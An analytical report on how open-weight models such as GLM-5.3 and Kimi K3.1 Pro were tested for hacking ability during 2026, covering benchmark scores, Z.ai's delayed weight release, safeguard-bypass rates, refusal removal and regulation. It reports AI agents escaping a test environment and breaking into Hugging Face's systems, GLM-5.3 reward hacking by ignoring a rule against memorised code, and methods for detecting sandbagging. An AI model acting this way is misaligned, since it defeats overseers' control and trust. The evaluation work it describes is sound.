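The 41 flaws differ, but this calculation treats them as alike. A model might have a fair chance of exploiting two or three of them and no chance with the rest. An attacker who needs only one working exploit would concentrate on the promising ones, so the average rate would be of little use. These intervals also cover only random variation, not errors caused by a faulty copy of the model or a poor test harness.

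### Retraining the model and looking inside it

Testers who hold the weights can also train the model further on hacking tasks, as a well-funded attacker might. They can train and keep the modified copy on isolated servers. OpenAI did this kind of training with gpt-oss before release, and outsiders can do it with any open-weight model after release. It is the slowest part of the work because testers have to repeat the tests on every retrained copy.

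CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, so it described its misuse results as a lower bound, covering only what people could get by prompting.

The possible gain from further training varies widely. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss. But KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 without changing the base model, the version that exists before the later stages of training. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, so a criminal group probably couldn't match that gain. Still, the result suggests that a model may have room to improve even if testers retrain it briefly and see little change.

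Retraining can also help testers look for abilities that a model doesn't show in tests. A model may score below its true level, which researchers call sandbagging, because training has taught it to hold back on hacking tasks or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Testers who can only use the model through an interface may be unable to tell sandbagging from a lack of skill.

Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on a few solved tasks and then testing it on different ones. A few examples can't teach much about hacking, so a large jump in score suggests that the skill was already there. It doesn't prove that the model was holding back, because the examples may have taught it to use the tools properly or to keep going for longer. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from misusing tools or stopping too early, and fixing those would raise its score without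 uncovering hidden knowledge.

Testers can also study activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They can instruct the model to do its best on some tasks and to fail deliberately on others, record the activations in both cases, and train a small program called a probe to tell them apart. They then run the probe on ordinary test attempts to check whether the model is holding back. The probe may instead learn to recognise the instruction to fail, or the difficulty of the task, and miss a model that holds back for other reasons. Testers can check for this by hiding a skill in a copy of the model and seeing whether their method finds it, but finding a skill they hid themselves doesn't guarantee that they would find one they didn't hide.

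Neither AISI nor CAISI reported such an inspection of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The models attempted most hacking tasks readily, so there is no particular sign that they were deliberately underperforming, but the published scores can't rule that out.

### What weeks of testing leave open

A low score can go out of date even if nobody changes the weights. Lebovic's test in April 2026 could pair DeepSeek V4 Pro only with models that existed then, and a budget that seems too large for most attackers in the first month may be ordinary a year later.

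Repeated attempts also help less against a defended network, where the first failure might alert staff, who could then close the way in. Even cyber ranges with active monitoring can measure only part of this effect, because organisations differ in their defences and response times.

Tests also cannot show who will use the model, because attackers choose their tools partly for reasons that no benchmark measures. Some security practitioners argue that an attacker would rather have a model that succeeds one time in ten and never refuses than a more capable one that always refuses. Other attackers may keep using tools they already know, or pay for access to a closed model through a stolen account. Investigators have to study real attacks to learn which models attackers chose.

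## August 2026: Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. The model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected during post-training, the stages that follow a base model's initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai wanted time to test the model with selected security partners and strengthen its safeguards. A news article reposted on traeai quotes the company warning of "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same abilities help both defenders and attackers.

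Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously delayed weights and publicly given safety as the reason.

The delay applied only to the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on launch day that customers could already use the model through Z.ai's subscription for programmers. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. It had also added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these measures, a downloaded copy would include only the refusal training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model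 once the weights were public.

### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai published its hacking scores in its online documentation, *GLM-5.3*, and later in the model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, that accompanies the weights.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (% solved) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (% of milestones) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
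| ExploitGym (tasks solved in 2 hours) | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in 6 hours) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card lists the Mythos 5 results under the name Fable 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

GLM-5.3 had the highest CyberGym score in the table, but it led Mythos 5 by only 0.7 points, or about 11 of 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran each task once, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The benchmark's public ranking did not include GLM-5.3 on August 18, according to *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), an article by the Italian IT company noze. The ranking does show that Z.ai's earlier models improved quickly at reproducing known flaws, from 23.5% for GLM-4.7 to 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1.

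GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench is equivalent to almost nine of the 16 milestones per flaw, compared with four for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's documentation doesn't give the number of flaws for which GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution. noze also points out that models sometimes reach a milestone through a different flaw from the one in the task. In the benchmark's study, the share of milestones reached through the intended flaw ranged from 36% to 83% across models. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

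ExploitGym is the hardest of the three tests. Even with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved only 15% of the 869 tasks, against 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hours aren't ordinary clock time, because Z.ai adjusted them for each model's typical speed, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* interprets this as giving the models equal token budgets. But if Z.ai converted tokens into time at those speeds, as its note seems to describe, the budgets were far from equal:

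tokens in two hours = speed × 7,200 seconds

In two hours, GLM-5.3 gets 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000, leaving aside time spent running tools. Kimi K3 would get 864,000 tokens in six hours, so it is fairer to compare its 70 tasks in six hours with GLM-5.3's 105 in two. GLM-5.3 is still well ahead, but by much less than when both models have two hours.

### Why learning to find flaws also improved exploitation

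Z.ai included examples and practice environments for discovering vulnerabilities in GLM-5.3's post-training data. It expected the model to become better at finding flaws and reasoning about them. As training continued, the model also began to plan complete multi-stage attacks. Z.ai called this cyber capability "emergent", which is fair for the exploitation skills but less so for the discovery skills, which the company had trained on purpose.

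The scores support Z.ai's statement that exploitation improved more than discovery. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the odds of solving a task rose about 1.6-fold on CyberGym and 3.7-fold on ExploitGym with six hours. Odds are more suitable than raw scores here because GLM-5.2 had already solved 77% of CyberGym, a score its successor couldn't have doubled.

This is partly because the two skills overlap. To prove that a flaw is real, a model often has to write an input that gets past a program's checks, reaches the faulty code and causes a crash. It then reads the error and tries again. Someone building an exploit has to do the same work before turning the crash into control over the program. If a model has learned how programs handle memory by looking for flaws, it can also use that knowledge in the later stages of building an exploit.

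Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on long programming tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. Other AI agents built many of the practice environments, and a "judge" agent tried each task to make sure it was solvable. The model earned its reward by passing automatic checks. This training probably taught it to stick to a plan and recover from mistakes, both of which help with exploits.

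Small improvements can add up quickly when an attack requires many steps. If a model must succeed at all six steps of an exploit, raising its chance of success at each step from 70% to 85% raises its chance of finishing from 12% (0.7⁶) to 38% (0.85⁶). This would help explain why the largest gains came on the tests with the most steps.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the improvement to training that rewarded the model for exploiting vulnerabilities. That may be right, but Z.ai's documentation mentions only data and environments for discovering them. If some of those environments also rewarded working exploits, the result would be much less surprising. Z.ai could isolate the effect of the security data and environments by training copies of the same base model with and without them, but it has not published such an experiment.

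### What the partners tested

In the best-documented work by Z.ai's partners, which began after GLM-5.2 came out, Chinese security teams used Z.ai's models to search for flaws in real software. Experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. By August 14, they had confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and web applications. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, and the oldest had been in the code for about 40 years.

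ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua University, Nankai University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the partners. (Zhipu is Z.ai's older name.) According to noze, Z.ai's public register on August 18 credited 1,364 findings, more than half of the total, to the company Clouditera Security.

The total therefore reflects work by several teams and more than one model, and GLM-5.2 alone may have found some of the flaws. This kind of search depends heavily on expert review. In one part of the original CyberGym study, cited by noze, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

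Finding flaws in other people's software is different from checking whether GLM-5.3 was safe to publish. Z.ai said its partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* reproduces the form organisations could use to apply. But Z.ai doesn't appear to have published which partners took part in the two-week evaluation, which tests they ran or what they found.

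### What Z.ai released

Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of August 28, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). noze dates the release to August 25, perhaps because Z.ai uploaded the files before announcing them. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced security abilities.

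The *GLM-5.3* model card repeats the scores from August 14 but doesn't include results from the safety evaluation or a list of changes to the model. Z.ai may have found nothing that needed fixing, or it may have strengthened the refusals without running the benchmarks again. Someone who had saved answers from the August 14 service could compare them with answers from a downloaded copy, but a difference might come from the service's filters rather than a change in the weights.

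Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use, modify and sell software with very few conditions. GLM-5.3's licence is almost the same, but adds a rule for companies that sell access to the model as a service and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rule exempts companies that build the model into a specific product for end users and those that only pass requests on to another host.

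In Li's statement, Z.ai did not explain the purpose of this rule, but it could serve as a safety measure. Large hosts serve many customers and can monitor what they do, so a review might lead them to add filters. The rule would not affect a smaller host or an attacker running a private copy. noze also notes that the clause alone puts the model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because some users need Z.ai's permission.

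Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence. By September 2, people had downloaded it 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times. Volunteers had also made several compressed versions of the main model for smaller machines.

### Whether the reported flaws were fixed in time

Researchers who find a flaw often report it privately and agree to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret to give the software's maintainers time to write a fix. According to noze, Z.ai's register listed 53 flaws (about 2%) as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo on August 18, ten days before Z.ai announced the weights.

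Nobody has published a count of the flaws repaired by August 28, and whether a flaw is under embargo doesn't show whether it has been repaired. But maintainers are very unlikely to have cleared the remaining 2,383 in ten days, which would have meant repairing about 238 a day across hundreds of projects. Users would also have had to install the updates.

Maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports. One open-source security team wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that its processes were "bursting at the seams". The team allows at most 90 days of secrecy, more than six times the two weeks for which Z.ai held back the weights.

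Publishing the weights also makes the embargoes less secure, because other people can use the same model to search the same code. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, argued in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because another person asking a similar question would get a similar answer. Lang's argument probably goes too far for the hardest flaws, which may take long runs, a good harness and expert review to confirm. But an attacker doesn't need to rediscover all 2,383 flaws, and GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, may have been able to find some of them.

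### The dispute over publishing the weights

Z.ai argues for publication on the grounds that defenders with little money and access need these tools most. Many small security teams and volunteers who maintain important open-source software are excluded from the restricted programmes that American companies run for their strongest hacking models. GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model cost $0.68 per task on a general set of tests by the company Artificial Analysis, compared with $2.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored three points higher. Z.ai offered to scan selected open-source projects for flaws, under the name Open Source Shield.

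Publishing the weights lets organisations use the model to inspect code that mustn't leave their own networks. It also prevents the provider from refusing defenders' requests. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their ExploitGym environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate after the safeguards on leading American models hindered its work. This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose provider can't refuse them, but it concerns an investigation and doesn't show that they need the model that is best at building exploits.

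Independent researchers also benefit. Some of their tests require the weights, but not a public release. Z.ai could have given AISI, CAISI or university teams private copies during the two weeks and published their findings before deciding whether to release the weights. It isn't known whether any government institute had such access.

Supporters can also argue that restriction only postpones the problem. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the article on traeai, called GLM-5.3 a step toward the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in its own cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking ability would almost certainly spread worldwide, and that the priority was to use the present lead for defence. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) urged the US government not to ban models with sophisticated hacking abilities, because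 defenders would turn to Chinese ones. He was writing about bans in general, so his argument doesn't settle whether a developer should publish weights.

Opponents of publication also expect the ability to spread, but argue that delay is valuable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this argument in *The Defender’s Window*, a blog post that Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* dates to August 16 and DeepLearning.AI to August 17. He wrote that OpenAI had limited its hacking capabilities to trusted defenders so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did, but that other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. The one due at the end of August, he wrote, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out that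 the post linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it.

Attackers can benefit from a release sooner than defenders. An attacker can start using a new model immediately and needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, fix it without breaking anything, and get the update onto every affected machine. If defenders turn out to need more time, nobody can recall the model. This is a stronger argument for delaying the weights than the possibility that criminals might use GLM-5.3, because it would apply even if defenders gained more from the model in the long run.

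Brockman had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The Hugging Face break-in showed that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every accident. Neither point rebuts the argument about speed. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, another competitor, agreed that GLM-5.3 would make attackers more capable, but also that it could help defenders.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 completed no full exploits in the July tests by AISI and CAISI. But GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on that benchmark, so the July result gives little reassurance about GLM-5.3. Attackers already had GLM-5.2, which CAISI found would help develop exploits despite its safeguards, and this is a better reason for calm. The added risk of publishing GLM-5.3 therefore comes from how much more capable it is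 than GLM-5.2, and by Z.ai's own figures the gain was large.

### What a two-week hold could achieve

Two weeks is long enough to run a good set of tests, correct faulty settings and warn the maintainers of the most exposed software, but not for those maintainers to repair thousands of flaws. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for earlier models, so the delay gives defenders roughly 7 to 11% more time. Anthropic had given its partners far longer with Claude Mythos Preview, and by late September they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

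The hold hindered defenders only slightly, because they could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service in the meantime. Only those who needed a private copy had to wait. The hold did almost nothing to address the objection that publication is irreversible.

A hold could meet that objection if the developer were willing to withhold the weights after a bad result. Z.ai announced the release date along with the delay and didn't publicly name a finding that would lead it to postpone again. It may have had such a criterion internally, but without a published one, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation could have stopped the release or only helped prepare for it.

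### Who could require such a delay

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers who offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU, even if the developers are based elsewhere. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of these models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

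The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold at roughly 42 trillion training tokens. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3. The European Commission can also classify a model by its abilities. The Act sets no waiting period before weights are published, but a developer may need time to complete the evaluation first. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, 12 days before Z.ai's announcement. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but for open weights this is useful mainly before publication.

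The American framework of June 2026 is a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, so it couldn't have forced Z.ai to wait. TensorFeed, a small technology site, argues that export controls wouldn't help either. The US had used them to take Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, but it can't stop a Chinese lab from posting weights or a programmer in Berlin from downloading them. The US government could still pressure American companies that distribute or host such models, including New York-based Hugging Face. That would make GLM-5.3 less convenient to obtain, but other sites could carry the same files. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

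China has the most direct power over Z.ai, because it can act before the weights leave the company. Its existing rules require a security assessment for public AI services that could influence public opinion, but not for model files that people download. China is also planning safety standards for AI systems. To affect releases like this one, the standards would have to require testing for hacking ability before the weights are published and give someone outside the company the authority to delay the release.

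## September 2026: what outside tests of GLM-5.3 found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17, 2026, 20 days after Z.ai announced the weights. Anthropic published its own on September 29, 32 days after the announcement. Nobody outside Z.ai had verified the company's scores when it announced the model in August.

CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note in Anthropic's assessment. This agrees with Z.ai's own table, where GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on every hacking test. The ranking means attackers gained something from the release even though they could already download the other two models. It doesn't show how much they gained, or how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models.

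Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this.

### Complete exploits

Z.ai's main evidence on exploit development was a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. A model could get that score by reaching almost nine of the 16 milestones on each of the 41 flaws without ever finishing an exploit, or by finishing about 22 exploits and getting nowhere with the other 19 flaws. The second kind of model would be far more useful to an attacker working alone. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 can finish exploits, so it isn't generally limited to partial progress, but the finding doesn't establish how often it finishes one. In July, Kimi K3 had finished exploits for none of the 41 flaws.

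Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site whose AI agents summarised an article in The Decoder, reports Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 writes exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview. Their ExploitBench scores are also close. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, a difference of about 18 milestones out of 656.

A gap that small is hard to interpret when the scores come from different testers. GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between two CAISI publications in the same month. GLM-5.3 could therefore be level with Mythos Preview on this test, or somewhat further behind than the reported gap. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind the newer Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% in Z.ai's table.

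If the two models are close enough to count as a match, the lag is

August 28 − April 7 = 143 days, or 4.7 months

In July it was unclear whether open-weight developers would take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. They apparently didn't, at least in exploit development, where the lag was 4.7 months, near the lower end of AISI's earlier range of four to seven. Barry's lag of six to seven months comes from an index that covers more kinds of hacking, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up faster on exploits than on other skills.

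Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version. According to Le Fil IA, it built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. "Reliable" describes the finished attack, which the model may have produced only after many failed attempts. If the $20.40 covers only the run that worked, the cost per success would be higher, but almost any criminal could afford even ten times that amount.

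By September 2, people had downloaded the smaller Flash model more than four times as often as the main one. Flash's MIT licence doesn't include the security review that Z.ai requires of the largest companies hosting the main model. Restricting only a developer's biggest model can leave a smaller one unrestricted even if it is capable enough to use in an attack.

### What the safeguard test measures

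Fasano and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Even the lower figure offers little protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently 64% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.64)ⁿ

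after n attempts, which is 87% after two and 95% after three. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may refuse a particular request every time, but an attacker can also reword the request or divide the task differently.

This rate also matters less once the weights are public, because an attacker can train the refusals out of a private copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. The rate measures only how easily someone can trick a model that still has its refusals. An attacker could have removed Z.ai's safeguards even if they had stopped every technique Anthropic tried.

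Attackers may not need to do the training themselves if they can find a copy that someone else has modified. Le Fil IA reports that copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were already circulating online by the end of September.

The bypass rate still applies to people who use an unmodified copy, including customers of hosting companies that add no filters of their own. It may also matter in the first days after a release, before anyone has shared a modified version. A model that refused more consistently would at least discourage casual misuse by these users.

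Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude reflects what an attacker faces in practice, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse. Anthropic can run filters on its servers in front of Claude, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its refusal training. A closed model would probably do better in such a comparison even if both companies had trained refusals equally well.

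It is also hard to tell whether GLM-5.3 refuses less than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, because CAISI used different requests and techniques when it tested GLM-5.2 in July. The type of test matters because GLM-5.2 refused most malicious chat requests but none of the exploit tasks.

Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 differs from other frontier models because Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. It does differ from Claude in this way, but less so from other open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network either. The change in August was that a model with weak safeguards could also finish exploits.

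### Interests of the testers

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and its assessment supports the case for keeping models that are strong at hacking closed. Anthropic also chose the techniques and ran them against its own product, whose defences it knows well. An outside group that ran the same test on both models would provide better evidence about how their safeguards differ.

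This objection applies less to the finding on exploit development. Anthropic gains little commercially by saying that a competitor's model that anyone can download is nearly equal to one Anthropic had reserved for selected partners, and Z.ai had advertised the same ability. CAISI has an interest in the contest between American and Chinese developers, but its ranking also agreed with Z.ai's claims. Z.ai and the testers disagreed mainly about whether publishing the model was responsible.

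In August, Z.ai had written that an open world "must also have an open shield", as Axios reported, and said its safeguards would separate harmful activity from legitimate uses such as repairing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Baptista and Chen reported the view that Z.ai's handling of the release showed Chinese developers becoming more sophisticated about risk. Anthropic's results don't refute that view, because a developer can release models more carefully than its competitors and still publish one whose refusals are easy to get around.

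Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious users, but accept Z.ai's point that defenders can benefit too.

### October tests of networks and current software

More evidence came at the end of October, about two months after the weights were released. Irregular tested the official weights on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, modelled partly on real incidents. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once.

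In the completed scenarios, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network when it needed them, and coordinated work on several machines. It also controlled remote desktops, wrote programs to extract data, and fixed them when they failed. Completing these scenarios takes a different kind of ability from building a browser exploit, because an early mistake can block everything after it.

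The score of three out of 13 may overstate what an attacker could expect if testers allowed several attempts at each scenario, and Pogorelec doesn't give the number of attempts. A model that completes a scenario in only one attempt out of ten, on average, has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The score may also understate what an attacker could expect, because a skilled person could help the model past a step where it gets stuck.

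Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than eight months later. Kimi K3 had solved its first scenario before then, so open-weight models began to make similar progress after a shorter delay, between seven and eight months. Both delays are longer than the 4.7 months for exploits, which fits AISI's July finding that open-weight models trailed by more on long attacks than on short tasks.

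GLM-5.3's lack of refusals is consistent with Z.ai's aim that it help with authorised security testing, since a security company had set up the simulated network. But a criminal can describe a real network as a simulation, and a model that receives only text and tool output may have no way to check.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used that code to get the right answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model reached the rewarded result by breaking a rule the test depended on. Irregular warned that training that rewards such answers could strengthen this behavior.

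This matters to defenders who want to use the model, because they may tell an agent to stay within one part of a network or leave a live database alone. A capable agent that ignores such limits could cause damage without anyone intending an attack. Irregular therefore advised organisations to test how well a model keeps to restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers. The test concerned a rule about memorised code, so it is only indirect evidence of how GLM-5.3 would treat limits on a real network.

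Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published a test of GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits on October 30. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), that ability was more than double its predecessor's. Z.ai's ExploitBench figures imply an increase of 2.2 times. The Japanese result is useful because it comes from a government body outside China and the United States.

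On the same day, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, reported an Epoch AI experiment on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 identified the underlying flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords or login cookies.

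ExploitBench also shows models the repair, but its 41 flaws all come from one part of Chrome. GLM-5.3 might have done well there because Z.ai had trained it on similar flaws, or because its training data contained published analyses of the same ones. In the experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 succeeded against another company's browser, so the first explanation is less likely to account for the whole gain. The second is also less likely, because many of the repairs in that experiment were probably too recent to appear in the training data. The experiment is therefore some of the strongest evidence that the model's exploit skills carry over to current software, but it doesn't measure how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws without seeing the repair.

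### Z.ai's August claims after the outside tests

| Z.ai's position in August | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 scores above Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 at hacking | CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models | confirmed |
| ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% | Japan's institute found that exploit ability had more than doubled | broadly supported |
| The model began to plan multi-stage attacks during training | Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | supported, with new figures |
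| Training teaches the model to reject malicious tasks | Anthropic got past its safeguards in 64–100% of tests | much weaker than presented |
| CyberGym score is slightly above that of Mythos 5 | Irregular found that memorised code helped in a similar task | open to doubt |

CyberGym is open to doubt because it uses open-source code. A model that remembers the repaired version could find the flaw by comparing it with the code in the task. In Irregular's test with inserted flaws, remembered code contributed to most of the GLM-5.3 successes that Irregular examined, though in some of those runs it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

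Memory may therefore have raised GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% without explaining most of it. CyberGym's standard task includes a description of the flaw, which leaves less for memory to add. The model's narrow lead over Mythos 5 is less certain, because it could come from a small difference in how much each model remembered. Memory does not explain well the previously unknown flaws that Z.ai's partners confirmed with its models, because no repaired version existed for the models to remember.

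To repeat Wang and colleagues' 2025 memorisation check on GLM-5.3, evaluators would need flaws that became public after the model's training ended. If its score stayed near 84% on those flaws, that would be good evidence of real skill. A large fall would suggest that the August figure partly measured memory.

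## October to December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of security data from training

In October 2026, Moonshot AI removed security material from the later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to make the published weights worse at hacking. Z.ai had taken a different precaution with GLM-5.3, holding it back for two weeks, but reported no change to what the model could do.

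Moonshot opened the model to users on October 23 (October 24 in Beijing). It planned to publish the weights by November 4, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). AISI dates the release of the weights to November. The Hugging Face download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* (Moonshot AI), lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size as Kimi K3.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Most of the model's knowledge therefore comes from training that Moonshot finished before it began removing security data.

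### What Moonshot removed

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the removal. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew, and traced the improvement to two sources: some security content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between the initial training on large amounts of text and post-training), and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

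Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is a generous reading, because somebody chose to include security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Those tasks may have been meant to help defenders, like the flaw-finding exercises that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot ran an in-house test on the released model and on a version trained with the security data left in. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its defences on, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution. Moonshot counted a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3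 and for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model.

| Model | Solved (%) | Not solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Removing the security data lowered the share of tasks solved from 90.5% to 81%, a relative drop of about a tenth, and doubled the share not solved, from 9.5% to 19%. The drop in tasks solved is more useful to an attacker choosing a model, because it shows that four out of five exploits still work. The increase in unsolved tasks is a fairer measure of Moonshot's method, because a model that solves nearly everything has little room to show a difference.

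Counting the best of three attempts also understates the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 54% on a single attempt, and a score of 81% would mean about 42%. That is a larger relative drop than in the headline scores, but an attacker could make up for it with only two more attempts per task, since on the same assumptions the released model would exceed 90.5% within five attempts. In practice, the tasks differ, and the released model may be unable to solve some of them however often it tries.

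The test may also be very small. All four scores exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, though 42 or 63 tasks would fit too. If there were 21, the measured effect of removing the security data is two tasks, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Removing the data probably weakened the model somewhat, but these scores are poor evidence of how much.

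The released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 even without the security data, a gain far larger than the loss from removing that data. Unless Moonshot's filter missed a lot of it, most of the gain came from ordinary training in programming and long tasks.

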